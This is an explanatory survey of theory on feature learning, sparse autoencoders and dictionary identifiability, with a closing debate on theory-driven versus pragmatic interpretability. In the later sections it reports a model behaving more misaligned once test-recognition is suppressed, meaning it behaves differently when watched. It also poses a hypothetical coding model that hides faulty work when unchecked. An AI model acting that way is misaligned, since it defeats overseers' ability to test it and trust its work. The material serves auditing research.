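In another group of theorems, only the label has structure. The inputs are usually Gaussian and are not built from a dictionary. In a single-index model, the label y = g(θ·x) depends on the input x only along one direction θ. In a multi-index model, it depends on r directions, with r much smaller than the input dimension d. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) reviews how many examples it takes to find these directions.

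Random initial weights have a cosine of only about 1/√d with θ, so the answer depends on how strongly the loss pulls them toward θ from there. We can write g(z) as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. Up to scale, the first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent ℓ of g is the lowest degree above zero that appears in this sum. The initial pull toward θ is proportional to the cosine raised to the power ℓ − 1. The table shows what this means for d = 10,000 if training uses each example once, ignoring constants.

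| Lowest term in g | ℓ | Initial pull | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d = 10,000 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 0.01 | d log d ≈ 92,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 0.0001 | d² = 100 million |

Using the same examples twice removes much of this difference, because the second gradient then depends on a nonlinear function of the label. For many functions, including z³ − 3z, a number of examples close to d is then enough. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) covers a broad class of models with several directions.

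With several directions, training often finds them in stages. Take inputs of +1 or −1 and the target

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

The first term makes z₁ correlate with the target on its own, so the network learns it first. Once the network has learned z₁, the second term adds only one new input, and the third term then adds one more. Targets that build up this way are called staircase functions. The target z₁z₂z₃ alone has no such steps, so training has to find all three inputs at once, which takes many more examples when d is large.

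These theorems mostly recover a subspace and not the individual features within it. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "feature learning" to mean weak recovery, an estimate that overlaps with the right subspace clearly more than chance would. With Gaussian inputs, nothing finer may exist. Since

z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)²,

a label that depends on the product of two features also depends on the squares of their sum and difference. Gaussian inputs look the same along either pair of directions, so neither pair has a better claim to be the features. Sparse inputs can settle the matter. If z₁ and z₂ are rarely active, their sum and difference are each active about twice as often, so the original pair is sparser.

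Bruna and Hsu note that most of the proofs about networks apply to training one layer at a time. They name one exception, Glasgow's 2023 proof that ordinary stochastic gradient descent learns the XOR of two inputs.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives an equation that the learned weights must satisfy, without following the training process. It starts from the fact that the gradient is zero when training has converged. The equation agrees well with the features of trained networks, but it holds at every point where training could converge, so it can't by itself determine which features a network learns.

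### From these proofs to language models

*Feature Purification* comes close to fully deriving linearity and sparsity for one layer. After training from random weights, each active feature mainly affects its own neurons, so the hidden activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions. However, the input already had this form. The theorem shows that a network can preserve linear, sparse structure, but it doesn't explain where that structure would come from in a language model, which receives text as a list of tokens and has to learn their vectors. To apply the theorem to a middle layer, we would have to assume that the previous layer already had sparse, linear features.

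The argument also relies on each neuron having its own threshold, so it covers only features represented by individual neurons. Like the arguments about silent neurons, it doesn't apply to directions in the residual stream.

None of the four proofs covers superposition in the hidden layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes interpretability as assuming far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features (k ≪ d ≪ n). In *Feature Purification*, the number of features equals the number of input dimensions and is smaller than the number of neurons. The other three proofs also give the hidden layer more neurons than there are features to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li, and Shi, Wei and Liang, say that their results extend to nearly perpendicular dictionaries, which can have more columns than the input has dimensions. That would allow superposition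 in the input, but it wouldn't show that training produces superposition in a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features.

Correlated features are less of an obstacle. Shi, Wei and Liang let the relevant patterns depend on one another, provided that each correlates equally with the label. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, analyse inputs that form correlated clusters around a few hidden yes-or-no variables, which also determine the label. When the correlation is strong enough, the number of examples a shallow network needs depends on the number of hidden variables and hardly at all on the number of input dimensions. Correlation makes learning easier here, but the result concerns the hidden variables, not each input feature.

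For deeper networks, *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes a theory in which each layer selects the features that correlate most with the target, given the previous layer's output. A feature emerges once its correlation rises above the random fluctuations in the data. The paper presents this procedure as a simpler stand-in for ordinary training, so its theorems don't directly describe gradient descent on all layers at once.

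Proofs for transformers simplify the architecture in other ways. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) covers tasks in which the answer depends on a small, fixed set of positions. In its model, attention scores depend only on token positions, so the network can learn which positions matter, but its attention can't respond to a concept in the text.

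None of the four proofs explains why a model trained on next-token prediction learns features that don't help with the very next token. Because of attention, errors on later tokens also change how the model represents earlier text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates the parts of the gradient that produce such features and estimates how much each contributes. It uses this method to trace the origins of the board representation in the Othello network and of grammatical features in a small language model. In a large pretrained model, the features with an unusually high or low influence on future tokens were often related to code and other formal reasoning.

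## If features are linear and sparse, does dictionary learning recover them?

Suppose a layer's activation vector h is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ. Researchers can record h for as many inputs as they like, but they can't observe the strengths fᵢ or the directions wᵢ. Sparse dictionary learning has to infer both from the recorded activations alone.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether an activation determines the feature strengths when the directions are known from the harder question of whether the activations determine the directions. If the directions are known, an activation determines the strengths as long as at most k features are active and any 2k directions are linearly independent, as in the postulate of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg. Without sparsity, the activations don't determine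 the directions. If W is the matrix of directions, f is the vector of n strengths and M is any invertible n-by-n matrix, the directions WM with the strengths M⁻¹f produce exactly the same activations.

Even with sparsity, two ambiguities always remain. Without changing the data, we can list the features in any order, and we can double a direction if we halve its strength. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adds a third ambiguity for cases where the number of features is unknown. A dictionary may then split one feature into several directions whose weighted sum gives the original.

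### Where two planes cross

Spielman, Wang and Wright proved in 2012 that sparse data can determine a dictionary with as many features as dimensions, provided the dictionary is invertible and the feature strengths are random and sparse. Each feature's strengths across all inputs form a row of numbers. The rows of the activation matrix are mixtures of these feature rows, and because the dictionary is invertible, the feature rows are also mixtures of the activation rows. Mixing two sparse rows usually gives a row with more nonzero entries, so with enough data, the sparsest mixtures of the activation rows are the feature rows. This argument fails under superposition, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions (n > d) has no inverse.

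Hillar and Sommer's 2015 result covers that case. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it requires sufficiently sparse and diverse data. A geometric example shows why both matter. Suppose at most two features are active at once and any four feature directions are linearly independent. Inputs with features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs with features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes cross only along the line through w₁, the direction of feature 1. If the data determine the planes, they also determine that line. In three dimensions, a crossing would not reliably identify a feature, because the plane for features 1 and 2 would also cross the plane for features 3 and 4, along a line that need not match any feature's direction.

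The same argument works for larger k, but it requires many inputs with the same set of active features. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 features out of 1,000, so most sets would never occur twice. A guarantee that the dictionary is unique in principle may therefore be of little use for a dataset of realistic size.

### Thunder and lightning

If two features always occur together, every combination of features contains both or neither, so no crossing of the planes isolates either direction.

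Suppose "thunder" has the direction (1, 0) and "lightning" has (0, 1). The two features always occur together, each with a strength between 1 and 2. Another dictionary has the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Activation | Strengths with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Strengths with (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2 | 2/3, 2/3 |

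Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, without negative strengths. But the usual sparsity penalty is lower for the second dictionary, the wrong one, because its strengths add up to about 25% less on every input after we rescale all directions to length 1. Training with this penalty could find the wrong directions every time, so agreement between training runs is weak evidence that a dictionary is correct.

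If thunder sometimes occurs alone, the second dictionary can't reconstruct those inputs exactly. It would need strengths of 2/3 and −1/3 to produce (1, 0), and sparse autoencoders don't allow negative strengths. But if such inputs are rare, the errors on them may add less to the loss than the dictionary saves in sparsity penalty on all the others.

Chen and colleagues require that any two of the n features rarely occur together. Among the occurrences of one feature, the fraction that also contain the other must be far below 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 features. The directions must also be nearly perpendicular, the number of active features must stay fixed as n grows, and the strengths must not be too small. Under these conditions, the data determine the directions approximately, up to order, scale and splitting, even if n is unknown.

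In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features that a dictionary learning method recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. Features of text often co-occur more than such limits allow. For example, every text about border collies is also about dogs.

### A guarantee for a modified autoencoder

A unique dictionary is only useful if training finds it. Chen and colleagues prove that a modified sparse autoencoder does. The hidden neurons of a sparse autoencoder, which researchers call latents, each have an offset that decides how easily they become active. Instead of penalising activity, the full method adjusts these offsets until each latent is active at a chosen rate. The theorem covers a simpler version and assumes that:

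- the data meet the conditions above, and the feature directions are random;
- all features are about equally common, and each is strong often enough;
- every latent has the same fixed negative offset, within a certain range;
- the latents' outputs are so small that they don't affect one another's training;
- there are enough latents.

After a fixed number of steps, every feature then has at least one latent whose direction almost matches it. As in *Feature Purification*, this latent happens to start out unusually well aligned with the feature, and a large enough autoencoder contains such a latent for every feature.

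If three equally strong features are active on each input, "enough latents" means at least about n³ under the formula, or a billion for 1,000 features. In simulations where the latents did affect one another, far fewer were enough. Once one latent has learned a feature, it removes that feature from the reconstruction error, so the others tend to learn something else. The theorem leaves out this effect. It also doesn't describe the latents that fail to match any feature, and in a real model we have no list of true features for identifying them.

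Chen and colleagues also tried the full method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba. The method produced more similar latents across different random starts than TopK, a common design that keeps only the largest activations. In three of four comparisons, an ordinary penalty on activation strengths produced more similar latents than the full method did.

### Right directions, wrong strengths

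Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a less favourable result for a simpler autoencoder. It has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder use the same directions. They derive a closed-form solution for features whose directions form opposite pairs or polygons. In this solution, the autoencoder uses exactly the true directions but can still compute the wrong feature strengths.

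In the paper's first example, feature 1 has its own dimension and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the autoencoder assigns them 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 2, the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1. Both sets of strengths produce the same activation, so no encoder could distinguish them.

The second example has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. Again, no method could recover the true strengths from the activation. But the autoencoder also misses the strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which would reproduce the activation exactly.

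Cui and colleagues prove that, in the limit where features are almost never active, the true directions are optimal and the strengths are correct, provided that no two directions have a positive inner product. Under that condition, the ReLU removes all interference when only one feature is active. But if each of 1,000 features is active on 1% of inputs, ten are active at once on average. For inputs with more than one active feature to be rare, each feature would have to be active on far fewer than one input in 1,000.

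The condition on inner products also limits the theorem to at most two features per dimension. Researchers often train dictionaries with more than 20 directions per dimension.

Without a sparsity penalty, good reconstruction is very weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. If activations have d dimensions, an autoencoder with 2d latents can reconstruct them perfectly by giving each axis one latent for positive values and one for negative values, whatever the features are. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix many features. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points. However, a more interpretable latent isn't necessarily a true feature.

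### Zero error without the features

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses a broader family of methods, with separate encoders and decoders. Its theory approximates the loss by treating features one at a time, so it too is accurate only when two features are rarely active together. The paper shows that the loss can be zero even when the autoencoder recovers none of the features.

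A dictionary can reconstruct two perpendicular features perfectly without separating them. Suppose latent 1 responds with 2 to feature 1 and with 1 to feature 2, and latent 2 does the reverse. Both latents respond to both features, but a suitable decoder undoes the mixing. A sparsity penalty would rule this out if the features often occurred alone, but the thunder and lightning example shows that a penalty doesn't always help.

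Training may also stop before it reaches zero error. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one latent responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2), while the other is dead. Slightly changing the encoder alone can't lower the loss, and neither can changing the decoder alone. Tang and colleagues prove that such points exist for a wide range of patterns in which latents share features, and suggest that gradient descent gets trapped there. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. In the two-feature example, the active latent could turn all the way toward one feature without raising the loss, but lowering the loss requires the dead latent, which gets no gradient because it never responds.

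This would explain why Tang and colleagues got a lower final loss when they reset dead latents while training an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B.

Tang and colleagues also analyse absorption, in which a general latent unexpectedly fails to respond to some examples. A "dog" latent might respond to huskies and retrievers but not to border collies, which have their own latent. They prove that if an encoder can group all the breeds under one latent, another encoder can split one breed off in this way. This shows only that absorption is possible, but the sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect it. If "dog" and "border collie" have perpendicular directions and strength 1, the penalty for using both is 2, while the penalty for a single latent along their sum is about 1.41.

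Tang and colleagues measured recovery directly on artificial activations built from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with each feature absent at least 99% of the time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. Recovery was 84% to 85% for three autoencoder designs that directly limit how many latents are active, and zero for autoencoders with ReLU or its variant JumpReLU. When they fixed some latents to known feature directions, the three better designs recovered 87% to 89% of the remaining features. Fixing latents this way on a real model requires knowing some of its features in advance.

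### The cost of computing the code in one pass

An autoencoder computes all the strengths in one pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves an optimisation problem for each input, which is slower. The accuracy lost by using a single pass is called the amortisation gap.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the amortisation gap can't be zero if n > d and two or more features can be active at once. This holds even when optimising separately for each input would recover the feature strengths perfectly.

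To see why, suppose latent i reads the activation along bᵢ and has to output the exact strength of feature i. If feature i stays at a fixed positive strength while feature j varies, the output must not change, so bᵢ·wⱼ must be zero. This holds for every pair of distinct features, and bᵢ·wᵢ must be 1. The n-by-n matrix of these inner products would then have rank n, but its rank is at most d, as in the lower bound of Garg and colleagues.

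The argument doesn't apply if only one feature is ever active, which fits the result of Cui and colleagues. It also concerns only the features' exact strengths, so a one-pass encoder may still correctly detect which features are present if the layer is wide enough for accurate linear readouts.

In small simulations with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features, sparse coding recovered the features' strengths with a correlation over 10% higher than an autoencoder's. On GPT-2, though, sparse coding and the ordinary autoencoder both scored around 0.6 when O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description when it would be active. Latents from an encoder with an extra hidden layer had a median score of 0.83. The researchers hadn't optimised sparse coding for that scale, so its low score may reflect poor training.

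### New combinations of old features

A one-pass encoder can also learn shortcuts from its training data. If feature 1 always appears with feature 2 during training, a latent can respond to feature 2 and still seem to detect feature 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by leaving certain combinations of features out of the training data and testing only on those. The task was to use the recovered strengths to predict whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

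Given the true directions, a standard per-input algorithm was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, with up to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained the necessary information. Autoencoders did much worse. Keeping an autoencoder's learned directions but replacing its encoder with the per-input algorithm hardly helped, because many of the directions were wrong.

The amortisation gap therefore exists, but learning the directions was the larger problem in these experiments. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the strengths and updating the directions, did well with up to 500 features. It reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. More data helped classical dictionary learning at small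 scale but didn't help the autoencoders.

On eight text classification tasks using real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the same classical method averaged 95.8%, a probe on the raw activations 95.6%, and the autoencoder 94.6%. These tasks don't test new combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark for natural text that does.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked at combinations in text more directly in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If latents stood for separate features, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Wide enough autoencoders came close to this on artificial data. In language models, adding adjectives also switched off latents that had been active for the noun, and the changes poorly matched people's judgement of the change in meaning. This may be a flaw in the autoencoder, but the model itself may also represent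 "shovel" differently when it follows "yellow".

### What the design of an autoencoder assumes

The encoder limits which concepts a latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), by Hindupur and colleagues, considers a latent's receptive field, the set of activations it responds to. For a latent to stand for one concept, this set has to match the region that the concept occupies. The encoder's architecture restricts the shapes this set can take, so each design contains an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space.

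A single ReLU latent responds only on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept that lies between two others. In the earlier example, it can't isolate the true statements at (1, 0) from the false ones at (1, 2) and (1, −2). A TopK encoder without offsets can't give separate latents to concepts that differ only in magnitude, such as the positions in an onion representation. Doubling an activation doubles every latent's reading, so the same latents still have the largest readings and stay active.

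The design of a decoder also reflects assumptions about how concepts are represented. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts dictionaries of directions with dictionaries of points. A dictionary of directions can capture the circle of months with a group of latents whose directions span the circle's plane, and no single latent has to correspond to a month. A dictionary of points places its points around the circle and reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of a few of them.

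The training loss also treats the features in different inputs as statistically independent, even when the inputs are neighbouring parts of one image. Vision models divide an image into small squares called patches, and an autoencoder's loss is a sum over patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches would leave this loss unchanged. But neighbouring patches often show the same object, and the researchers found that in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, their activations predict one another better than those of random patches from the same image.

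The loss therefore doesn't favour one latent that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered bits of it. Mencattini and colleagues observed such fragmented latents, and changed the loss to encourage agreement between neighbours while still allowing local detail. This improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data, although these data followed the same spatial model as the new loss. On DINOv2, the latents matched concepts better, but the reconstruction lost some fine detail.

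### From classification to readable features

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines results of this kind into one argument for why interpretability can work. Their earlier preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), explains the argument's three steps in detail.

| Step | What it provides | What it assumes |
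|---|---|---|
| Linear identifiability | The representation is a linear function of the features behind the data | A classifier at the global minimum of its loss, a specific model of the data, and as many dimensions as features |
| Sparse coding | The features themselves, up to order and scale | The linearity from the first step, few active features, suitable directions, varied data, and an algorithm that finds the best solution |
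| Interpretability tests | Evidence that the recovered features are the right ones | True features are easier for people to understand than mixtures of them |

The first step uses a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to classify inputs, rather than the results on next-token prediction. The two steps can't yet be combined because their assumptions conflict. The theorem requires as many dimensions as features, but the second step is meant for layers that may have far fewer. The theorem also assumes the features lie on a sphere, where many can be active at once, while the second step requires them to be sparse. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. For a layer in superposition, the linearity that sparse coding relies on is therefore still an assumption.

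As evidence for it, they compared a vision model's representation of an elephant and a pink ball in one picture with the sum of its representations of each object alone. The combined representation was similar to the sum, and ten further examples supported the pattern.

The third step is necessary because nobody knows the true features of a real model. One test gives people a list of words that activate a latent, plus one that doesn't, and asks them to find the intruder. Klindt and colleagues note that the answer can depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. The assumption behind these tests is also weakest where dictionary learning is most likely to fail. A mixture of "thunder" and "lightning" may be as easy to understand as either one alone, so a latent that mixed them could still score highly.

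Klindt and colleagues also point out that a plain sum of features can't represent which features belong together. The features "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" add up to the same vector for a blue triangle beside a red square as for a red triangle beside a blue square. A dictionary could recover all four features correctly and still give the same result for both pictures.

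## Does interpretability need its assumptions derived from theory?

No theorem shows that the middle layers of a language model form the sparse sums that recovery guarantees assume. Researchers still use probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on those layers, often successfully, and disagree about whether the missing derivation matters.

### The case for a derivation

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that predicts from first principles how training shapes a network. They hope it will support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks. They name four assumptions of that field that a theory of learning should make precise and, where necessary, challenge:

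- Linear representability: features correspond to meaningful directions.
- Locality: features, and the circuits that use them, sit in particular parts of the network.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones.

They want to know when each assumption holds, when it fails, and in what sense it follows from training and data. One of their ten open problems is how to define a feature. Without a definition, it is unclear what would count as a missing feature, so nobody can call a list of features complete.

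*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also lists the lack of theoretical foundations as one of the field's problems, but concedes that confused concepts can still be useful.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a more modest demand, that researchers state their assumptions. They borrow it from econometrics, where researchers who claim a cause have to state the conditions under which their data would reveal one. For example, if steering a model with a direction from an autoencoder's dictionary changes its behaviour, this shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but it is a separate assumption that the dictionary contains the model's own features.

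Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in the ten interpretability papers they checked. Six papers discussed some of the assumptions and four discussed none. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and details such as the venue and year, which would be unlikely to mention one. The sample of ten is therefore better evidence, though small. It supports asking researchers to state their assumptions, which they could do without proving them.

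### The case for testing tools on tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the opposing case. In this 2025 post, the interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety problem.

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers didn't need a theorem about linear features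 to use this method, or even a good understanding of the model.

On this view, researchers can test an unproved assumption directly. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Anyone with access to the weights can check this without knowing why training produced the direction. A derivation also has premises that need checking. The theorems on next-token prediction, for example, assume freely adjustable embeddings or a simplified model of text, and testing a theorem's conclusion is often easier than checking how well its premises describe a real model.

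Supporters of theory can reply that a test covers only the cases that someone tried, and that researchers need theory to know what a measurement means. For example, Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity. The team later could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low it had to be. Tang and colleagues used theory to give a partial answer, with examples in which an autoencoder reaches zero error without recovering any feature.

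The team concluded instead that it should have used proxy tasks sooner. It had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder latents would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team learned more from this result than it had from reconstruction error. But it had derived the prediction from an idea about interpretable features, so the result also shows that a task is most informative when it tests a theory.

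Another common objection to theory is that language models are too complicated for it. Simon and colleagues agree that a full account will take a long time, but point out that partial theories are already useful. One such theory lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Neel Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and later the same year presented his team's new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The post's appendix grants that the most important insights may come from undirected research and that some of the field should pursue it, but the post argues that the next researcher to join the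 field would probably do more good on practical problems. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh doubts that the two aims can coexist, because the one with a measurable score tends to crowd out the other.

### Good scores from an untrained network

A tool's success can stand in for theory only if the tool would not have the same kind of success without learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and of versions of it with random weights. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

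The researchers scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by how well a language model's descriptions of them predicted their activity. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The descriptions for random networks were correct. For example, one latent in an untrained network responded to the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. A random network gives each token its own consistent vector, and the vectors of different tokens remain distinguishable in later layers.

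Matrix multiplication also preserves sparse sums. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

If a linear layer W receives a sum of directions D with sparse strengths z, its output is a sum with the same strengths and new directions WD. This argument doesn't cover the nonlinear parts of a network, but in small simulations, autoencoders could sparsely code the outputs of a random layer with a ReLU even when the inputs were unstructured noise. An autoencoder that finds sparse, interpretable directions may therefore have found structure that was already in the text, or that any network of this design would add.

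Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents were mostly active on just one or a few tokens at every depth. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference, because a latent that is active on a single token is easy to describe.

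### Directions that stay near their starting points

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. In one version, they started each decoder direction at random and kept its cosine similarity to that starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The table compares that version with ordinary training when about 160 latents are active at once.

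| Measure | Ordinary training | Directions near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are close, although an appendix reports that ordinary training was still significantly better in most comparisons. The restriction is also loose enough that the restricted autoencoder could learn a good deal about the features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

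Versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter test. With a fixed random decoder, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, clearly below the trained version. The 58% is still high for directions that have nothing to do with the model, but most of it may come from the size of the dictionary. For a vector with no structure, the 160 best-aligned of 73,728 random directions capture about 40% of its squared length, compared with 7% for 160 directions chosen without regard to the vector.

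Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of autoencoders in general. If near-random directions edit facts as well as learned ones, success at editing facts isn't evidence that the learned directions are the model's features. A pragmatic researcher, however, may only need the tool to edit facts.

### Another seed, other features

Even ordinary training doesn't produce the same dictionary every time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000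 on Llama 3 8B.

Comparing more runs turned up more matching latents, but slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but not all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

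Agreement depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders that penalize activation strengths agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared. But agreement doesn't make a dictionary correct, as the thunder and lightning example showed.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model uses. Peng and colleagues show that the disagreement between dictionaries is also compatible with a single true set of features. If their postulate holds, a limited dictionary should recover the most common features but may fill its remaining space differently each time. They therefore predict that many features in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one, and that dictionaries trained on different texts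 should share the features that occur often in both.

They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector. At the same threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 directions had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%.

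These tests could have failed, so their results support the postulate. They don't show that training causes the linear structure, since the directions might also appear in a random network that passes on the sparse structure of its input. The approach is still a middle position between the two camps.

### An audit that finds something

How much theory an audit needs depends on its result. Suppose auditors worry that a coding model represents "nobody will check this" and that this representation affects when it hides faulty work. They train a linear probe on examples and find a direction. When they subtract it, the model hides faults in 2% of tasks instead of 20%, and still writes code as well as before. Subtracting random directions of the same length has no effect.

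This finding depends on very little theory. It requires only one direction that has the effect the auditors measured, so it would hold even if most of the model's features were nonlinear and no dictionary could list them.

The direction that the auditors found may mix "nobody will check this" with a related concept, such as "this task is unimportant". The intervention may also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lin and Liu count the assumption that interventions use the model's normal route among those that researchers leave unstated. The auditors can test for both problems by checking whether the direction's strength without intervention predicts hidden faults in new tasks, including important ones that nobody checks.

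### An audit that finds nothing

If the auditors find no such direction, the result is more reassuring the more likely the search was to find the concept in a model that had it. If one model in ten has the concept, and the search gives a false alarm for 1% of the models without it, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

| Chance of finding the concept if present | Concept present, after a positive result | Concept present, after a negative result |
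|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 77% | 7.3% |

A positive result is fairly convincing even if the search is poor, because its strength depends mostly on the false alarm rate, which auditors can measure with random directions and random networks. The strength of a negative result depends on how often the search misses, so if the search finds only 30% of such concepts, a negative result barely changes the initial estimate of 10%.

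For a search with a sparse autoencoder, the chance of a miss depends on several conditions:

- The concept has to be linear, unlike the colour of a disc in the Othello network.
- It has to be sparse, and few other features may be active with it, or interference can hide it.
- It has to be common enough in the text on which researchers trained the autoencoder.
- It has to have a latent of its own, instead of being divided among several others.
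- The auditors' test inputs have to make the model use it.

Harmful concepts may hardly occur in ordinary web text, so missing rare features is a serious problem. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. This was a harsh test, because 100 dimensions are barely enough for that many active features even with an ideal decoder. Still, an auditor could not have told from the reconstruction score that most features were missing.

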